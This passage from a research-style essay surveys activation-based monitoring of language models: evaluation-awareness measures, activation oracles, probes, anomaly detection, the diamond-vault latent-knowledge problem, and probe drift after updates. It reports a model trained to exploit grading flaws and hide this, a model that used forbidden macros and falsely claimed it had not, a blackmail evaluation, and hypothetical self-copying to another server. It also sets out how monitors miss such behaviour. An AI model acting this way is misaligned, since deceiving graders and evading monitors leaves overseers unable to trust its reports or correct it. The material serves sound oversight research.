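Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, though it never mentioned a test in them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations. In seven of the ten evaluations where the measure exceeded 5%, the model never mentioned a test.

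The low figure for ordinary conversations is reassuring, because if the judge wrongly flagged even one description in 100, and its errors were independent, about 39% of all transcripts would count as aware. The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction for "this is a test", and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.

The percentages still don't measure how often the model believed it was being tested, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. The measure was clearly too low on an evaluation in which the model could blackmail an engineer. There, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion. The written remark was a small part of a long reply, so 50 random tokens could easily miss it, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did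 not mention a test. The measure is therefore better for comparing evaluations than for ruling out awareness in any one evaluation.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read, and further training didn't make them less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the general theme right, as is typical, but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about themes are more often true than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

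A researcher can check such claims against the original text, but can't check a claim about what the model intends this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer something that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and look for independent evidence before relying on them.

Researchers tested the method on a model that exploits flaws in its grading system. The model's training included an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. An auditing agent had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents given the method's descriptions succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse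 features helped agents find individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

This is a real improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't establish that a model is free of problems. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the grading flaws as a general phenomenon, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular flaws.

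The verbalizer also requires too much computation to monitor ordinary traffic. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would mean generating about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe, by comparison, needs only a multiplication and a sum for each token.

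A model may also have information that it can't put into words. The researchers give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't describe, although other methods can detect it. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) call a model's verbalizable representations its "J-space". To find a danger outside that space, a team would need a method that doesn't rely on the model being able to describe it.

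### Asking questions about activations

The descriptions cover whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor wants to know. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer specific questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" Designers usually start with a copy of the model under study, insert activations into the copy's prompt, and train it on questions with known answers. An auditor can then ask about a new concept without training a new probe.

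Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. For example, one could ask why the assistant gave an answer, or whether it had acted "out of ethical concern". The second question suggests an answer, and an oracle can produce a plausible explanation to fit it. A description that mentions ethical concern without such a hint is stronger evidence.

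An oracle can also fail on one particular concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", but must not say it. They then trained oracles to answer questions about activations and tested whether the oracles could name the word.

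The table shows that, for models that had learned only the game and gave helpful clues, an oracle trained on the model it has to read does worse than one trained on a different model.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

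An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore bad at finding "leaf", though it could often still find "moon" in another model. Linear probes could detect the word it had missed inside the oracle, so the oracle contained the information but didn't report it. One possible reason is that a word present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

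The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, where all the oracles did worse. The one-word secrets in this guessing game are also much simpler than a hidden goal. Still, if a new version of a model has the same hidden tendency throughout its activations, retraining an oracle on that version could make the oracle worse at reporting the tendency. Before relying on a "no" from the oracle, an auditor should test it on models with known secrets and compare it with an oracle trained on an earlier version.

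### From a discovered concept to a probe

Prose descriptions, features and searches can reveal a concept that nobody had listed, but they take too much compute or are too unreliable to use for raising alerts. A probe takes little compute and is often accurate, once someone knows what it should detect. It therefore makes sense to use the first three methods to find a concept, then train a probe on labelled examples to detect it.

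Parts of this already work. De Santis and colleagues followed this order when they drew their list of concepts from an image classifier's features. Balasubramanian and Feizi's search method produces a direction for each concept it finds, and that direction can serve as a simple probe. On ten concepts, these directions separated real cases from near misses better than an activation oracle did, with an AUROC 0.10 higher.

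Discovery can also improve the examples for a concept already on the list. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues looked for autoencoder features that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set only instructions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training their probes. The ordinary probe then outperformed the autoencoder, but part of its success may be due to the autoencoder's role in improving the training data.

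Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods, such as looking at the ordinary texts to which a probe gives its highest scores. Because the flaws are in the examples, a team can also find them using features from a small public model before training a probe on a larger one. It doesn't need an autoencoder for the model it wants to monitor.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much work remains after a concept is discovered. In one training task, the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program in which it claimed it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the descriptions of the model's activations, this line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone.

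A team that wanted to watch for this would have to choose a concept, such as "makes a false claim about following instructions", "thinks about a grader" or "tries to mislead a grader". Each would flag different cases. For example, a model that thinks about a grader while doing honest work fits only the second. The team would then need examples that do and don't fit the chosen concept, and a test on tasks unrelated to macros.

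A probe trained with the descriptions as labels for those examples would learn any systematic mistakes in them, as it does with other machine labels, so people have to check at least a sample by hand. For awareness of being tested, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

They also had to decide what counted as awareness. A description that read "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not, because the model might have recognised only the style of the question. A broader definition would have produced higher percentages from the same activations.

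Human choices also enter earlier. The verbalizer learned to write from summaries, and the prompt used to generate them listed the kinds of thing worth mentioning, such as grammar, genre and tone. The researchers admit that this introduced biases they did not measure. With sparse features, someone chooses the texts used to name each feature. With an oracle, the auditor chooses the question, so a concept the auditor never thinks of goes undetected, just as it would if it were missing from a list of probes.

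## What a list fixed in advance cannot cover

Designers can measure what a list lacks for a known task, but not for a danger that nobody has thought to test for. The model may also use concepts that people have no word for, or categorize things in ways that don't fit the questions on the list. And a good list can stop working when the developer updates the model.

### Dangers nobody listed

A linear probe responds only to changes along its own direction. Suppose a "cyber attack" probe has weights (1, 0, 0). It gives the activations (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 9) the same score, so nothing encoded only in the third number can set off the alarm. A monitor with 300 linear probes on an activation of 4,096 numbers can respond to at most 300 independent directions. A change in a random direction would have, on average, only about 7% of its squared length in the space those 300 directions span.

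The directions that represent real dangers are not random, so an existing probe may catch a new kind of case, as Checkervarty's "high-stakes" probes did. But those cases still fell under the concept the probes were trained to detect. If a model copies itself to another server without saying anything false, there is no reason to expect a probe for lies to respond.

One proposed answer is anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual instead of anything named. A simple version measures how far an activation $h$ is from those in ordinary traffic:

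$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average ordinary activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.01. A shift of 1 from the average in the first adds 0.25 to $D^2$, while the same shift in the second adds 100, because the second number normally varies very little.

A large distance doesn't tell a reviewer what is unusual. Anomaly detection over concepts tries to provide that, and it also takes the task into account:

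1. A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active while the model works.
2. A second model reads the names of these features and a description of the task.
3. It flags any feature that seems to have nothing to do with the task.

A model booking a holiday has little reason to use the concept of biological weapons, so an active feature for that concept would raise an alarm even if nobody had put it on a list. Researchers could test this with a harmless secret task, such as telling a model to end every answer with an animal fact, then checking whether animal features become active before it writes the fact.

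The difficulty is that unusual and dangerous are different properties, as these invented cases show.

| Task | Active concept | Unusual for the task? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a beach holiday | biological weapons | yes | possibly |
| Book a beach holiday for a retired weapons inspector | biological weapons | yes | no |
| Plan a city's defence against an epidemic | biological weapons | no | no |
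| Fix a program so that it passes its tests | ways to fool the tests | no | yes |

The second row is a false alarm. Even an excellent anomaly detector would raise many false alarms, because most unusual things are harmless. At the earlier base rate of one bad case in 10,000, if a monitor flags the most unusual 1% of cases, at most one in 100 of its alarms can be correct.

The last row is a miss because a detector trained on runs like those Goodfire examined would treat reward hacking as normal. The method also depends on the feature dictionary, which may lack rare concepts. Because of these weaknesses, anomaly detection is better suited to choosing cases for a person to examine than to blocking replies. Even then, it helps only if the person can understand what the detector found.

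### Concepts people have no word for

Chess is a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, because programs play it better than people and a good move is easy to recognise afterwards. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for ideas that strong players might not know, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

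The method starts with pairs of positions, one from the line of play that AlphaZero rates best and one from a line it rates lower. An optimisation procedure then searches for a direction in the activations along which the position from the better line always scores higher. Suppose the better and worse positions have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1) in one pair, and (5, 2) and (2, 2) in another. The direction (1, 0) would work because it scores each position by its first number, and 3 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 2.

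Many directions found this way are useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples of it and checked whether that network chose better moves in new examples. To test whether the concept was novel, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could express it better than activations from human games.

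Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. This suggests that experts can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone has a name for it. However, the study had only four participants and only compared their results before and after, so practice with this type of puzzle may explain some of the gain.

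Learning a model's concepts would be harder in monitoring than in chess. A grandmaster can immediately check whether the lesson worked by comparing a move with AlphaZero's, but a reviewer who thinks they have understood "concept 214" in a language model usually has nothing to check their understanding against. The study also used some of the best chess players in the world, and no monitoring team can count on reviewers who are that good at everything the model does.

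Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), suggests that familiar concepts may be hardest to find in the part of a network that matters most. In a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". That may be right, but low accuracy for known concepts doesn't show what has replaced them, and the network could also have dropped information about the centre after using it to choose a move.

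People can invent words for things they have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts and that new words would let the two communicate. Some words would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would name a machine concept for people to learn. A useful word has to be general enough for many contexts but specific enough to carry precise information. For a monitor's alarm, "unusual activity" would be too general and "the pattern in Tuesday's third transcript" would be too specific.

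As a demonstration, the researchers taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its replies and another that makes them more varied. These words give people more precise control, but people already understood length and variety. The examples are therefore better evidence for teaching human concepts to machines than for learning new concepts from them. Monitoring for dangers that have no name would require learning from machines.

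### When the labels record what people believe

Monitoring can fail even for a concept with a familiar name if the model has information that the people labeling the examples lack. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what will happen in the vault, and its owners want to know whether the diamond is still there. The owners train a second component, the reporter, to answer that question from the system's internal state. The training labels come from people who watch the vault through a camera.

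| What happens | Camera shows | Reporter that gives the truth | Reporter that gives what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photo of it in front of the camera | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The two reporters agree in the first two cases, so examples like these can't distinguish them. If the third case is added to the training data, a person who sees the diamond on camera will label the case "yes", and training will then penalise the reporter that answers correctly. A better camera would expose this thief, but a system with a better model of the vault than its owners have could still account for a trick that the new camera misses.

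Jayabahu's game had a similar ambiguity, but the researcher knew the true value and could resolve the ambiguity by adding conversations with rivals. In the vault, nobody outside the system knows the answer in the case that matters.

Even if all the labels are correct, training might favour the reporter that gives people's beliefs. Suppose the system represents the vault as patterns of light, forces and materials, with nothing that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault". The truthful reporter would need a complicated translation from those patterns to the human concept. The other reporter only has to predict what a person would conclude from the camera, which may be simpler. Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, including a preference for reporters that are simple or fast, and described cases in which each would fail. These are thought experiments about the worst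 case, so they don't show how often real probes fail this way.

### Do capable models arrive at the same concepts?

The translation would be easier if capable learners tended to divide the world in similar ways. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models increasingly agree on which examples are similar as they become more capable. If people's concepts reflect the same structure, a powerful model might well have a representation of "the diamond is in the vault" that a simple probe could find.

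Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested part of this idea by training a probe on one language model and using it on another. The numbers in two models' activations don't correspond, so the researchers described each text by its angles to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

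Suppose that in one model a recipe has the activation (1, 0), an exploit (0, 1) and a new request (0.6, 0.8). The request is at an angle of 53° to the recipe and 37° to the exploit. In a second model, the same three inputs have the activations (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The activations are different, but the angles are the same, so a probe that uses the angles can work on both models.

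The researchers used 300 or 600 anchors and combined the activations from all layers. They chose which model's probe to transfer by how well it worked on other models, without using labels from the target. The table gives the average AUROC.

| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Trained on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
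| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The correct one of two answers, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |

Ordinary probes moved between two models of the same size did no better than chance, so the anchors matter. These results are good evidence that separately trained models organise some information in similar ways, but the similarity has limits. On the maths task, transferred probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from outside the original group. A probe trained on that model itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present but the transferred probes did not detect it.

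TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to the vault, because its questions target popular misconceptions. It also had the largest loss in the table. Most of that loss came from one weak model on which every transferred probe performed near chance, so the result is only slight evidence that truth is harder to transfer than other concepts.

Language models learn from similar text, so agreement between them doesn't show that they agree with people about everything. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess without human games. Grandmasters could apparently still learn some of its concepts, which suggests that a gap between human and machine concepts need not be permanent. But the researchers had selected those concepts partly because they were easy to teach.

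Full convergence wouldn't solve the problem of the vault either. A capable model needs a good representation of what people believe to predict what they will write. It would then have one natural concept for "the diamond is there" and another for "people think the diamond is there". The labels would still match the second wherever the two differ. Convergence makes it more likely that the model has a suitable concept, but the designer still has to find examples that pick it out.

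### Probes that go stale

Developers regularly fine-tune their models or release new versions, and an update can change activations enough that an old probe no longer works. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four concepts on two models, then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

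| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% |

The drop in performance varied as much across concepts as across updates. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

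*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a much smaller effect from larger changes. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. He then used the probes on each model's chat version and on a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If nothing else changes, a 35° rotation leaves 82% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts along the old direction, so a probe can still rank them about as well.

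The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, whose prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and Duan used the same prompts for the most stable of his four concepts. Where the probes are applied may matter too. Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos's averaged the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and chat models with little loss when applied to the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the chat model often identified authorship less well than those trained on the base model.

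A probe that still works after an update also keeps its faults. In another collection, the transferred probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language.

A monitor can also fail seriously while its AUROC stays stable, because AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful and harmless alike, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

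Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in public models. Before an update, they set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and they did not change it afterwards. The table shows four of their 18 tests.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 9.5 | 71% → 89% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
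| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tuned version to second | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In ten of the 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test (the second row of the table), the rate fell by more than half, but the monitor caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed these changes.

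The OLMo results suggest that the step from a base model to an assistant matters most, although the prompt format also changed at that step. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo models, using probes that detect whether a model recognises a test. The probes' directions were almost identical across three later training stages (cosine similarity of at least 0.998), but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

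Shifted thresholds are easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In nine tests, mostly on base models that had become chat models, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic.

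If the ranking has also got worse, a team can run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 111 probes that needed repair, and each one recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70, which is a low standard for a working alarm. When Shire and Kim tried such maps, one type preserved the ranking but left the false positive rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. A team that uses a map should therefore reset the threshold.

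*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model to lower a monitor's score can make the monitor less informative, because the score may fall while the behaviour continues.

A probe can become less accurate even if the model stays the same, because people start using it for something else. Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes to predict whether a model would solve competition maths problems. The probes' AUROC was 0.78 on new competition problems, but 0.63 on school-level word problems given to the same models. Anchored probes scored 0.75 on the word problems.

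A change of use can also make the concept itself too narrow. The Gemini probes check what users send, which makes sense when the danger is a person asking for help with an attack. If a company later lets the model work unsupervised on its servers, the model might start an attack that no user requested. A new threshold wouldn't help, so the designers would have to define a concept for the model's own actions and collect examples of it.
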